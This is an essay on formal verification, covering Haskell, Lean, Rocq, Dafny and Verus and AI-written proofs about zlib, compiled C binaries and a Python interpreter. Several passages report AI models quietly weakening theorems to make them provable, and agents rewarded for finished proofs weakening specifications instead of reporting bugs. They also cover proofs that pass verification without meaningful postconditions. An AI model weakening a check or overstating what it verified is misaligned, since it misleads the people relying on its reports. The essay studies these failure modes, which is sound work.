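Haskell's guarantees also depend on programmers avoiding certain functions. A presentation of LiquidHaskell gives the example of `unsafeIndex`, which reads a byte from an array without checking that the position is within it. For the three-byte text "dog", position 2 returns the code for "g", position 10 returns 0 from memory outside the text, and position 10,000,000,000 crashes the program. All three calls pass Haskell's type checker, but a refinement type requiring the position to be within the text would reject the last two.

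Like Dafny, Liquid Haskell has an `assume` keyword, which lets programmers state a property without proving it. Programmers need it for outside libraries. Domínguez and Spiwack also recommend it when a property is easier to justify by hand, though they warn that a wrong assumption can make the checker accept faulty programs. Programmers can also introduce a contradiction by accident. One developer added a definition, after which every property in the program passed, and then discovered that the new definition contradicted another.

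### Who uses it

That developer was one of 19 whom Gamboa, Reese and colleagues interviewed and observed for *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types* (2025). Twelve were new to Liquid Haskell and worked through a two-hour session. The other seven had used it before, six of them in academic work, but the researchers classed only one as a current user. Twelve of the 19 said they had to change how they wrote Haskell to suit the verifier. One said that after adding a single property to finished code, "it was all red". Newcomers also wrote weak specifications. Several specified only that removing an element makes a queue shorter, not that it makes the queue exactly one element shorter. The sample is small, as in the Dafny interviews, and the newcomers' exercise involved an unusual data structure.

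Some of the trouble comes from the tool. Domínguez and Spiwack, who want ordinary programmers to use refinement types, ran into 18 bugs in it during a study of code that tracks variable names in a compiler. Checking their larger example took three minutes, though the solver ran for only 11 seconds of that. They concluded that the tools are "not ready for widespread use". *A hundred pull requests for Liquid Haskell* (Domínguez, 2025) describes a release to which about ten people contributed.

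Refinement types appeal to programmers because a solver writes most of the proof, so they take less work than systems where people write proofs themselves. Fonseca, who helped run the usability study, long preferred them for this reason. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend* (November 2026), Fonseca says the tradeoff may no longer make sense because AI models have become so good at writing proofs, though it could matter again if the price of using those models rises.

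## Lean and Rocq, where types can state theorems

Lean and Rocq are both functional programming languages and proof assistants. Their types can express any mathematical statement, including the "for every" conditions that refinement types lack. The programmer writes the proof, usually with some help from automation. Gérard Huet and Thierry Coquand began Rocq in 1984 under the name Coq. Leonardo de Moura, one of the creators of the solver Z3, started Lean in 2013. According to Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, Z3 had worked well for finding bugs at Microsoft, but its proofs about whole programs were too brittle.

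### Types that mention values

A dependent type is a type that can mention values. Lean's ordinary type `List Int` covers lists of every length. The definition below creates a list type that includes the length:

```lean
inductive Vec (α : Type) : Nat → Type where
  | nil : Vec α 0
  | cons {n : Nat} : α → Vec α n → Vec α (n + 1)
```

Here `α` is the type of the elements and `Nat` is the type of natural numbers. `nil` is the empty list, of length 0. `cons` puts an element in front of a list of length n and produces a list of length n + 1. These are the only ways to build a `Vec`, so a value of type `Vec Int 3` has exactly three elements. A function that returns the first element can require a `Vec α (n + 1)`, which rules out empty lists.

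The length can also be a number that the program learns only when it runs. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a blog post about writing a decompressor in Lean, includes a function that reads n bytes from a stream and returns a value of this type:

```lean
{ ba : ByteArray // ba.size = n }
```

Such a value consists of a byte array `ba` and a proof that its size is n. The decompressor later takes the first byte of a block it has just read. If the block were empty, this step would have undefined behaviour in C, and most modern languages would catch the error at run time. Lean requires a proof that the first byte exists. The programmer can supply one because the program read exactly as many bytes as the block's header specified, and a short theorem shows that this number is always one for this kind of block.

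### The largest element in Lean

A Lean version of `largest` can have its complete specification as its type:

```lean
def largest : (l : List Int) → l ≠ [] →
    { m : Int // m ∈ l ∧ ∀ x ∈ l, x ≤ m }
  | [],             h => (h rfl).elim
  | [x],            _ => ⟨x, p₁⟩
  | x :: y :: rest, _ =>
      let ⟨m, q⟩ := largest (y :: rest) (by simp)
      if c : x ≤ m then ⟨m, p₂⟩ else ⟨x, p₃⟩
```

The function takes a list and a proof that the list is not empty. It returns an integer m, with a proof that m is in the list and that no element exceeds it. The names p₁, p₂ and p₃ stand for proofs that the programmer has to write:

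- p₁ shows that x is in the list [x] and that nothing in that list exceeds x.
- p₂ covers the case where x ≤ m. The inner call returned m with a proof q that m is the largest of the remaining elements, so nothing in the whole list exceeds m.
- p₃ covers the case where x is greater than m. Nothing in the rest exceeds m, so nothing in the whole list exceeds x.

The first equation is for the empty list. A caller could reach it only with a proof that the empty list is not empty, which is a contradiction. The programmer therefore doesn't have to supply a result.

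The Haskell versions without a condition on the result still passed if the programmer typed `min` instead of `max`. The same mistake here would swap m and x in the last line. The function would then need proofs of false statements, so it could not compile.

### Programs as proofs

The type of `largest` can also serve as a theorem: every non-empty list of integers contains an integer that no element exceeds. The program proves this theorem, because for any such list it produces the integer and a proof that it has the required properties. Other statements correspond to types in the same way:

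| Statement | What counts as a proof |
|---|---|
| A and B | A proof of A together with a proof of B |
| If A, then B | A function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| For every x, P(x) | A function that takes any x and returns a proof of P(x) |
| There is an x with P(x) | A particular x together with a proof of P(x) |
| A false statement | Nothing, because its type has no values |

The recursive call in `largest` does the work of induction, since it uses the claim for a shorter list to prove it for a longer one. This is valid only if the recursion ends. Otherwise, a programmer could prove anything with a function that calls itself forever:

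```lean
def bad (n : Nat) : False := bad n
```

Lean rejects this definition. It accepts `largest` because each call receives a shorter list than the one before.

Checking a proof therefore means checking the type of a program, which the kernel does. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes Lean's logic with six forms of expression: variables, named constants, functions, function calls, function types, and the types of types. To check the call `largest l h`, the kernel looks up the type of `largest` and confirms that `l` is a list of integers and that `h` proves `l` is not empty. The kernel also has to decide whether two types are the same, which sometimes requires calculation. For example, `Vec Int (1 + 1)` and `Vec Int 2` are the same type because 1 + 1 evaluates to 2.

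De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, says a suitable kernel is a few thousand lines long. A person could read all of it, unlike Z3, which has half a million lines.

### Errors in the kernel

Lean's kernel has contained serious errors. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, but that developers introduced some when they added features to Lean 4 to make it faster. Carneiro responded by writing a second checker in Lean itself. It is 20% to 50% slower than the original but can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Carneiro (2026) later proved parts of the kernel correct, which exposed another soundness bug.

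On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about sequences of whole numbers. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it because Lean's kernel failed to check part of certain data type definitions. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the same gap to prove that 0 = 1. Exploiting the gap requires a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean and builds definitions, because Lean's normal input checks would catch the error.

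The false proof also passed an independent kernel called nanoda because of a second, unrelated bug, according to excerpts from the Lean team's account in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but made a different mistake there. Its developers had fixed that mistake a week earlier, so a current copy would have rejected the proof. Carneiro's checker had the same bug as Lean's kernel because it copied that part of Lean's design.

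The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another soundness bug, fixed six days earlier, which a researcher found with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. De Moura commented that "this is going to keep happening" because AI models are good at exploiting such bugs. Lean FRO now plans a command that rechecks a project with several kernels, and wants every user to do this routinely.

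### What dependent types cost

**Termination.** Many useful functions don't obviously terminate. A decompressor, for example, runs until it reads an end marker in its input. A common workaround is to give the function an extra number, called fuel, which decreases with every call. The function stops when the fuel reaches zero, so it clearly terminates, but the programmer has to prove that the fuel never runs out too early.

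**Proof repair.** Proofs depend on details of the code. If a programmer changes `x ≤ m` to `x < m` in `largest`, the function still returns the same results, but `c` is now a proof of a different statement. A version of p₂ that used `c` directly would no longer type-check, though one that used an automatic procedure for the arithmetic would probably survive. Larger changes can affect a whole project. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an engineer at the formal-methods company Galois, describes a project in which one badly chosen data type made a necessary theorem false. Replacing the type meant rewriting several definitions and proofs.

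AI models now do much of this repair. Lean FRO reports that Ilya Sergey, a researcher in Singapore, used Claude for a 39,000-line Lean proof about the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. The proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to supply new proof strategies.

**Code that suits the proof.** AI models proved the main properties of a table in the ImperialViolet decompressor in about 20 minutes, but they first had to change the code that built it, because Lean's proof tools have trouble with loops that update variables. The finished decompressor is ten times slower than the standard tool. Lean programs can be slow partly because Lean updates an array in place only if nothing else refers to it, and otherwise copies it. Rust's compiler would report the extra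 reference under its ownership rules, whereas the Lean program still compiles but runs much more slowly.

### Proving inside the type or afterwards

The type of `largest` contains its specification, so the code and the proof are one program. A programmer could also write `largest` as an ordinary function from lists to integers, with a default result for the empty list, and then prove a separate theorem:

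```lean
theorem largest_correct (l : List Int) (h : l ≠ []) :
    largest l ∈ l ∧ ∀ x ∈ l, x ≤ largest l
```

With the first method, every caller receives the proof along with the result, and nobody can run the function before the proof is finished. But a change to the type can affect every function that uses it. Types that include numbers can also be awkward. The kernel does not treat `Vec Int (1 + n)` and `Vec Int (n + 1)` as the same type, because it cannot calculate either sum while n is unknown. The programmer has to prove the two equal and convert between them.

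The second method keeps the code simple and lets people add theorems later or replace a proof without changing the program. For example, the specification of the decompressor's file format gives three sample tables for testing, but a theorem separate from the code covers every table the function can produce. It states, among other things, that each table has the right size and never leads to an invalid position.

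Proving afterwards also works for code in other languages. Microsoft is rewriting its cryptographic library SymCrypt in Rust and verifying it in Lean, using Aeneas to translate the code. According to Lean FRO, the engineers write normal Rust instead of a special subset, and have kept the proofs up to date as they optimise the code for new processors. This approach adds the translation into Lean to the trusted base.

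### CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and other researchers verified in Rocq. Its main theorem states, roughly, that the machine-level program CompCert produces behaves as the C program allows. A team that uses it no longer has to worry that the compiler will break a property they proved about the source code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* puts the work at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq.

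In 2011, another group tested C compilers, including CompCert, with Csmith, a program that generates random C code. As kirancodes recalls in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the testers found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation steps but did find some in its unverified front end, which reads the C source. The random tests reached both parts.

Compiler proofs have since become much faster to write. A researcher working on CertiRocq, a verified compiler for functional programs, had needed several months to prove by hand that one of its transformations was correct. In February 2026, Claude wrote a comparable proof of 7,800 lines in about four days. It had the earlier proof as a template, and the researcher gave it advice when it got stuck but wrote none of the proof. The researcher warns that AI models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to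 prove.

### An AI converts zlib to Lean

The compression library zlib is part of countless programs. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of Lean FRO had Claude convert it from C to Lean with little human guidance. De Moura describes four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format.
2. This version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude stated and proved theorems about it.
4. Claude began a faster version and a proof that it is equivalent to the first. This work was still in progress in February.

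The main theorem is about compressing data and then decompressing the result. For every compression level and all data d of less than 2^30 bytes (one gibibyte), decompression succeeds and returns the original:

decompress(compress(d, level)) = d

The size limit exists because Claude used fuel and chose an amount that was enough only for inputs up to that size. In a later version, the caller sets the limit. AI Engineer (2026), the site of a conference for software developers, reports that the project took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof.

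The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller or to follow the zlib format, so two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Evidence for those properties comes from the tests. The theorem also applies only to data that the compressor produced, so it doesn't cover the damaged or malicious files that an attacker would send.

### Fuzzing the verified code

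In April 2026, kirancodes had Claude attack the Lean library by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. Before the test, kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation in case Claude would give up early if it knew the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times. Claude also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib.

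The fuzzers found no memory errors in the library's own code. This is impressive because such errors are common in code that reads compressed files. But much of this result is due to Lean itself, which prevents ordinary code from reading outside an array even if nobody has proved any theorems about that code. The experiment also didn't include an unverified library for comparison.

Claude did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered:

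- **A buffer overflow in Lean's runtime**, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. For n = 2^64 − 1, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The program would then try to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes. An archive of only 156 bytes could trigger this.
- **A crash in the archive reader**, a part of the library with no theorems. It trusted the size stated in a file's header, so a tiny file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory.

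The first bug affected every version of Lean 4 until Lean FRO's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) fixed it on April 14. Such requests now produce an out-of-memory error.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits reported a more subtle problem in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Proofs in Lean use a function's logical definition, but the running program sometimes uses a separate compiled version for speed. The two versions disagreed for one function that extracts part of a text. When the function was called to extract one byte at an extremely large position, the logical version returned an empty text and the compiled version returned the whole text. A correct proof about the function could therefore be wrong about the running program.

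Lean lets a proof run compiled code and accept the answer. Researchers combined two conflicting answers, one of them from compiled code, to derive a contradiction and "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of assumptions showed that the proof relied on compiled code. The developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

Programmers can also create such gaps themselves. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean compiles the program with only a warning. jorendorff (2025) used it in place of a proof that position 3,000 exists in an array of three elements, and the program crashed.

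### Could such a language become mainstream?

Interactive proof has always been hard to learn. The Galois engineer had years of experience in formal methods but still felt "stupid and frustrated" while learning Lean in 2025, and thinks these tools never spread because most people find them too demanding. AI models may remove that obstacle. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected them to make formal verification mainstream. In *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?*, ploeh (2026) suggests that dependent types could suit machine-written code even if people find them inconvenient.

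De Moura goes further and argues that progress is now limited mainly by the platform, not by AI ability. As Lean's creator, he has an interest in this view, but the speed of recent work supports part of it. In 2025, the Galois engineer thought that using Claude had been slower than writing the proofs by hand. A year later, Sergey estimated that it had saved months. In November 2026, Keles concluded in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI had indeed made verification mainstream, but cautioned that people mean very different things by "formally verified" and that systems with that label still have bugs.

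Proofs could become more widely used without ordinary programmers writing in Lean. In *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, Hansen (2026) argues that good proof assistants and capable AI models will achieve little unless the engineers who build everyday software adopt them. Hansen wants a language that runs everywhere from web browsers to embedded computers, and that engineers understand well enough to reason about what they have proved. Fedorin agreed in late November that such a language is needed. One design question Fedorin discusses is how the language of the programs should relate to the language of the proofs. Lean uses one language for both, while proofs about C need a separate logic to describe the code.

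By mid-2026, people had installed Lean's editor extensions more than 250,000 times, and about 9,000 public projects depended on the language. But its developer, Lean FRO, calls it unrealistic to expect AI developers to give up Python, and is building a way to call Lean from Python. Other groups are leaving existing code in its own language and having AI models write the proofs. Fonseca cites the company Harmonic, whose AI system fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version gives the same results as the original.

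## AI-written proofs about compiled C code

Programmers using SPARK, Dafny or Lean write their code in a form that suits proof. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the verification startup Theorem instead tried to prove properties of existing code without changing it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

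### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. A fuzzer needs an entry point, a small function that takes an arbitrary string of bytes and passes it to the library in a suitable form. An entry point for the C function `largest` could look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
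{
    int a[16], m;
    int n = size / sizeof(int);
    if (n < 1 || n > 16) return 0;
    memcpy(a, data, n * sizeof(int));
    largest(a, n, &m);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function with millions of inputs and reports any that make it fail. Claude had to prove that no such input exists. If B is the compiled program, the theorem has this form:

for every input d of less than 64 MB, B exits normally when run on d

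EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 entry points exit normally, which rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the more than 2^500,000,000 inputs below 64 MB.

Using fuzz tests also reduced the work of writing specifications. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that software automatically converted the libraries' existing entry points into formal specifications. Theorem's earlier *lf-lean* proposes a similar idea, using generators to produce specifications for a whole class of tasks so that people don't have to write one for each.

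But the theorem is only as strong as the entry point. The one above covers arrays of up to 16 elements. It would not reveal the aliasing error, because `m` is always separate from the array. It would also accept a version of `largest` with `<` instead of `>`, which returns the smallest element without crashing. To rule that out, a programmer could add a line before the final `return`:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) assert(m >= a[i]);
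```

A failed assertion counts as a failure, so the theorem would then include half of the function's postcondition. Without such assertions, a proof that a program cannot crash doesn't rule out many other errors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that errors in a program's logic rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

### Proving machine code

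The proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design. A mathematical model defines how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory, and each proof applies this model to the program's instructions. A compiler error cannot invalidate the result, because the proof is about the code the compiler produced.

Proving properties of the compiled code also avoids disputes about what the C code means, because a machine instruction has only one meaning. Runtime Verification, a company that rewrote some Linux kernel code in Rust, found that a calculation of a buffer's size could overflow. Standard C leaves the result of this overflow undefined, but the kernel's developers compile with an option that makes the number wrap around. The company had compiled the extracted code without this option, and the compiler optimised it differently. A proof about the source has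 to assume one of these two meanings.

However, compilation removes much of the information that makes proof easier. The C contract for `largest` refers to an array `a` and a length `n`. In the binary, both are numbers in registers, and nothing marks where the array ends. The proof has to establish which addresses belong to the array and show that writing to `m` doesn't overwrite something else the program needs.

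The proofs are correspondingly long, totalling about 180 million lines of Rocq according to OpenNET. A binary of 18,000 instructions has about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. In one case, 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof, or roughly 1,600 per line of C. The proof of seL4 needed 23 lines per line of code and established a much stronger property. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the binaries also contain code from other libraries, which the 391 lines probably leave out.

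Keles puts the project's total at a billion lines. The lower figure fits the individual proofs better, since 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would total about 143 million.

The proofs are too long for anyone to review, but as Kleppmann argues, the checker rejects any invalid proof that an AI model writes. People still have to examine the theorem, the model of the machine and the rule that turns fuzz tests into specifications. A mistake in any of these could affect all 239 results.

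### Bugs and limits

An attempt to prove a false theorem eventually fails, and the step where it fails can point to the error. If Claude cannot show that an address lies within a buffer, some input may put the address outside it. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The affected libraries had already been fuzzed by OSS-Fuzz, so this is strong evidence that the proofs can find bugs that testing misses.

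Claude also proved a stronger property of the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, namely that it follows RFC 1950, the published definition of the zlib format. The main theorem about the Lean version of zlib does not cover this.

The guarantees apply to programs that run in a single thread. In a program with several threads, one thread could change memory between any two instructions of another, so a proof would have to consider every possible interleaving of their steps. The programs are also statically linked, so each binary contains all the library code it uses. Most desktop and server programs instead load shared libraries when they start, and a different version of a library could invalidate the proof.

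The theorem is about a model of RISC-V and Linux, so the program could still fail if real hardware behaves differently from the model. Most servers and personal computers use other processors, and a proof about a RISC-V binary does not automatically apply to the same source code compiled for them. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof for x86, which is more common than RISC-V but harder to model. The proof covers a complete Linux process running a statically linked program, and Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

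### A Python interpreter in Rust

The same project also produced a new interpreter, written in Rust, for a subset of Python. A Verus proof shows that the interpreter conforms to a formal definition of Python. The definition is meant to match CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code.

Writing such a definition is difficult because Python has no precise specification, and in practice CPython's behaviour defines the language. Andrews and Zhang explain in *Formalizing CPython* (2026) that the manual covers normal use but gives little detail on odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while Python is searching the dictionary for it.

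The project therefore ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, leaving roughly 850 programs that differed. According to OpenNET, these were known edge cases.

The proof and the tests catch different mistakes. Comparing the interpreter with CPython can expose an error in the definition of Python, whereas the proof succeeds as long as the interpreter follows that definition. But the proof should fail if the interpreter goes wrong on even one very unusual program, which random tests may never generate.

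Andrews and Zhang combine the two methods on CPython. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy its functions into Lean line by line and test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent, which had not written the copy, reviewed the result. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the work covered 16% of CPython. It led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which described ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

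### Does the design of the language still matter?

Languages such as SPARK and Dafny exist largely because proofs about C took too much work. If AI models can write those proofs, there is less reason to adopt a new language. ImperialViolet argues more generally that once a theorem states the right thing, the contents of its proof hardly matter as long as the proof exists. On this view, a 630,000-line machine-written proof is as good as an elegant 600-line proof.

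Leaving code alone also avoids the risks of rewriting it. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes a rewrite, from Python to Rust, of the main service through which customers reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Making sure it behaved like the old service was harder, because customers of a live system often rely on quirks that no test covers. Runtime Verification faced the same problem with its kernel code. After fixing one mismatch, the company ran the C and Rust versions on 54,019 inputs and found no differences. This is useful evidence, but much weaker than a proof that the two are equivalent.

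A language's guarantees also depend on its compiler. When Anthropic asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is really safe, Claude found dozens of counterexamples. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of them, a five-line program with no unsafe code that reads memory after freeing it. The compiler had accepted such programs for more than seven years. A proof about the compiled program would not have relied on the compiler's faulty check.

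The same figures support the case for language design, because most of what Claude proved about the C libraries is that they don't misuse memory. In safe Rust, the compiler guarantees this without any proof from the programmer. The guarantee is weaker than a proof that a program always exits normally, because Rust programs can still panic, but it leaves far less to prove.

Developers also have to maintain proofs as the code changes. ImperialViolet gives two exceptions to the claim that only a proof's existence matters. Developers need to structure proofs so that they can repair them after a change, and very complicated proofs can make a checker use enormous amounts of memory. Both problems are likely to be worse for binaries. A small edit to the source or a new compiler version can change which registers a program uses and where it stores its data. In Dafny, by contrast, proofs about a method's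 callers depend only on the method's contract.

AI could make this less important by writing a new proof for every release. Whether that is practical depends on how much each proof costs and how much of it can be reused, for instance for library functions that many programs share. According to Leip, a reusable method for x86 programs was a goal of that project from the start.

The strength of the property also matters. A rule such as "never crashes" applies to any program, so software can generate the specification. But the full specification of `largest` has to mention an array and its elements, and people can check it more easily in terms of the source code than in terms of registers and addresses. The zlib proof shows that stronger results about existing C are possible, but it had a published standard to work from, and most programs don't. Hansen favours verifying existing code where possible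 and rewriting the rest.

Cheap proofs have clearly weakened the case for a language designed for proof when the code is existing C that nobody is going to rewrite, but the case remains fairly strong for new code. Anthropic and Theorem used Rust and Verus for their interpreter, where they wanted to prove more than the absence of crashes. That is only one choice, and they did not try to prove the same thing about a C version.

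### Success rates in Dafny, Verus and Lean

If the language still matters, AI models should find proofs easier to write in some languages than in others. The vericoding benchmark seems to show this. Vericoding means giving a model a formal specification and asking it for both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The original paper, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), reported these results for models available at the time:

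| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

This order is to be expected, because Dafny's solver fills in most of a proof, while in Lean the model has to write more of it. But the specifications differed across the three languages, so some of the difference may come from harder tasks. A weak specification is also easier to satisfy than a strong one in any language.

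The rates also depend heavily on how the models are used. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) repeated part of the benchmark in Lean with newer models. With the original method, closed American models answering without extended reasoning did about as well as their predecessors. The models did much better as agents that could search Lean's library of mathematics and try again after errors. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 specifications this way, with up to 50 calls to the model for each.

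These 423 specifications are a small part of the Lean benchmark, so the rise from 27% to 95% is only a rough measure of progress. It does show that the low figure was not inherent to Lean. If a different procedure can change the rate this much, the gap between Dafny and Lean in 2025 is poor evidence about which language suits AI models better.

Verus has a similar history. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier attempt in which GPT-4o proved at most 20% of the tasks from several real systems. The paper's best combination of model and agent proved more than 80% of the 849 tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 did better with a general coding agent and a short prompt than with a system that gave them detailed advice about Verus.

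Yang and colleagues also show why benchmarks of small problems are a poor guide to real software. Tasks in an older benchmark averaged 32 lines, compared with 947 for tasks from real systems. Loops are rare in the systems code, but one loop in the Atmosphere microkernel needed 149 lines of invariants.

### Specifications become the bottleneck

In all these benchmarks, the model receives the specification. In practice, somebody has to write it, and this work becomes more important as proofs get easier to produce. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue shared by several threads. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, they have to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether memory allocation can fail, and which operations other threads cannot interrupt. A checker can't make these decisions. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime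 Verification, which sells help with such decisions, but they also give evidence that AI models often get them wrong.

In one study of systems that translate mathematics into Lean, for example, a system received a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The system produced a Lean theorem in which x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem's assumption can never hold, and the false claim becomes provable.

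Another study tested an agent on graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements the agent wrote, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Formal models of real software have the same problem. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the data store etcd keeps its copies consistent, the result closely followed the paper that introduced the general method and reflected little of etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, such formal models scored close to 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

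Tolmach and Klaus warn that rewarding an agent for completed proofs gives it a reason to weaken the theorem instead of reporting a bug. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues told their agents not to change any precondition or postcondition, and ran a separate program to check that they hadn't.

### An audit of verified programs

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examine what it means when an AI system reports that its code passed verification. They distinguish three kinds of failure:

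- **The verifier rejects the proof.** This is the only failure that most published success rates count.
- **The proof has no connection to the specification.** A specification exists, but the method's postconditions never refer to it.
- **The specification does not express what the user wanted.** The proof is valid, but the program can still be wrong.

Their examples ask for the largest number in a list. In the case of a disconnected proof, a correct definition of the largest element stands in the specification, but the method has no postcondition that uses it. Dafny therefore never has to prove that the result is the largest element. The case of a wrong specification amounts to this:

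```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The postcondition refers to the specification, and Dafny accepts the proof. But for the list [5, 3, 7] the method returns 0.

To measure how often proofs lack a connection to the specification, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing system in which a model writes Dafny code and the Dafny compiler translates it into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, they generated ten programs for each problem in three collections of simple programming tasks. They then ran a quick automatic check for a postcondition that mentions something defined in the specification.

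| Benchmark | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

Dafny accepted almost every HumanEval program, but about 95% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but not that the program solved the problem. Although the word "verified" suggests much more, the result is about as informative as a proof that a C library cannot crash.

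A postcondition such as `r == 2 * x` can be a complete specification but fail the check because it does not refer to a separate definition, so these figures do not mean that 98% of the proofs were worthless. The check also passes a definition that is always true. The model was following its instructions, too. Its sample prompt contained a list of expected results and a method without a postcondition. Dafny assumes those expected results during the proof and tests them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such proof results, not the system that produced them.

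Their own system rejects any proof that fails the check. They added this rule after finding that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted didn't meet it. When they ran the system's Rust programs on tests the model had not seen, 11.48% of the verified programs failed on one benchmark and 14.82% on the other. The most likely cause is a wrong specification, but a faulty test or a mistake in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also be responsible.

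A separate check can catch some wrong specifications by turning the postcondition into a program and running it on correct and incorrect answers. For [5, 3, 7], `MaxCorrect` accepts the wrong answer 0 as well as the correct answer 7, so it is too weak. The check needs examples of wrong answers, and it cannot detect a missing requirement unless one of those examples violates it.

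## Neural networks built to carry a robustness guarantee

Much of the work of writing specifications is unnecessary for robustness, because one short specification fits every image classifier: changing a picture by less than a stated distance must not change its label.

Researchers can try to prove that a finished network is robust, much as Claude proved properties of existing C binaries. Or they can restrict the network's structure or training in advance to make the proof easier, as SPARK does for programs.

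### Why exact checking is hard

Exact checking is possible for ReLU networks, but the number of cases can double with every neuron, and there is probably no general way to avoid this. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

A benchmark called SAT ReLU shows where the difficulty comes from, because its networks have logic puzzles built into them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how it works. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and solving it means choosing values that satisfy all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this condition fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. A single neuron can detect that:

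ReLU(b − a − c)

The neuron outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 otherwise. A network can add up the outputs of one such neuron for each condition, and the total is zero exactly when the values solve the puzzle. Two more neurons for each variable x rule out values between 0 and 1, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Proving that the total never reaches zero proves that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this kind.

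### Interval bounds

Verifiers save time by calculating bounds on the output instead of working through every case. The simplest method replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the network. Take this function, for x between −1 and 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

One of the two terms is always zero and the other is the size of x, so f(x) lies between 0 and 1. Interval bounds give a wider range:

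1. x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x.
2. ReLU(x) therefore lies in [0, 1], and so does ReLU(−x).
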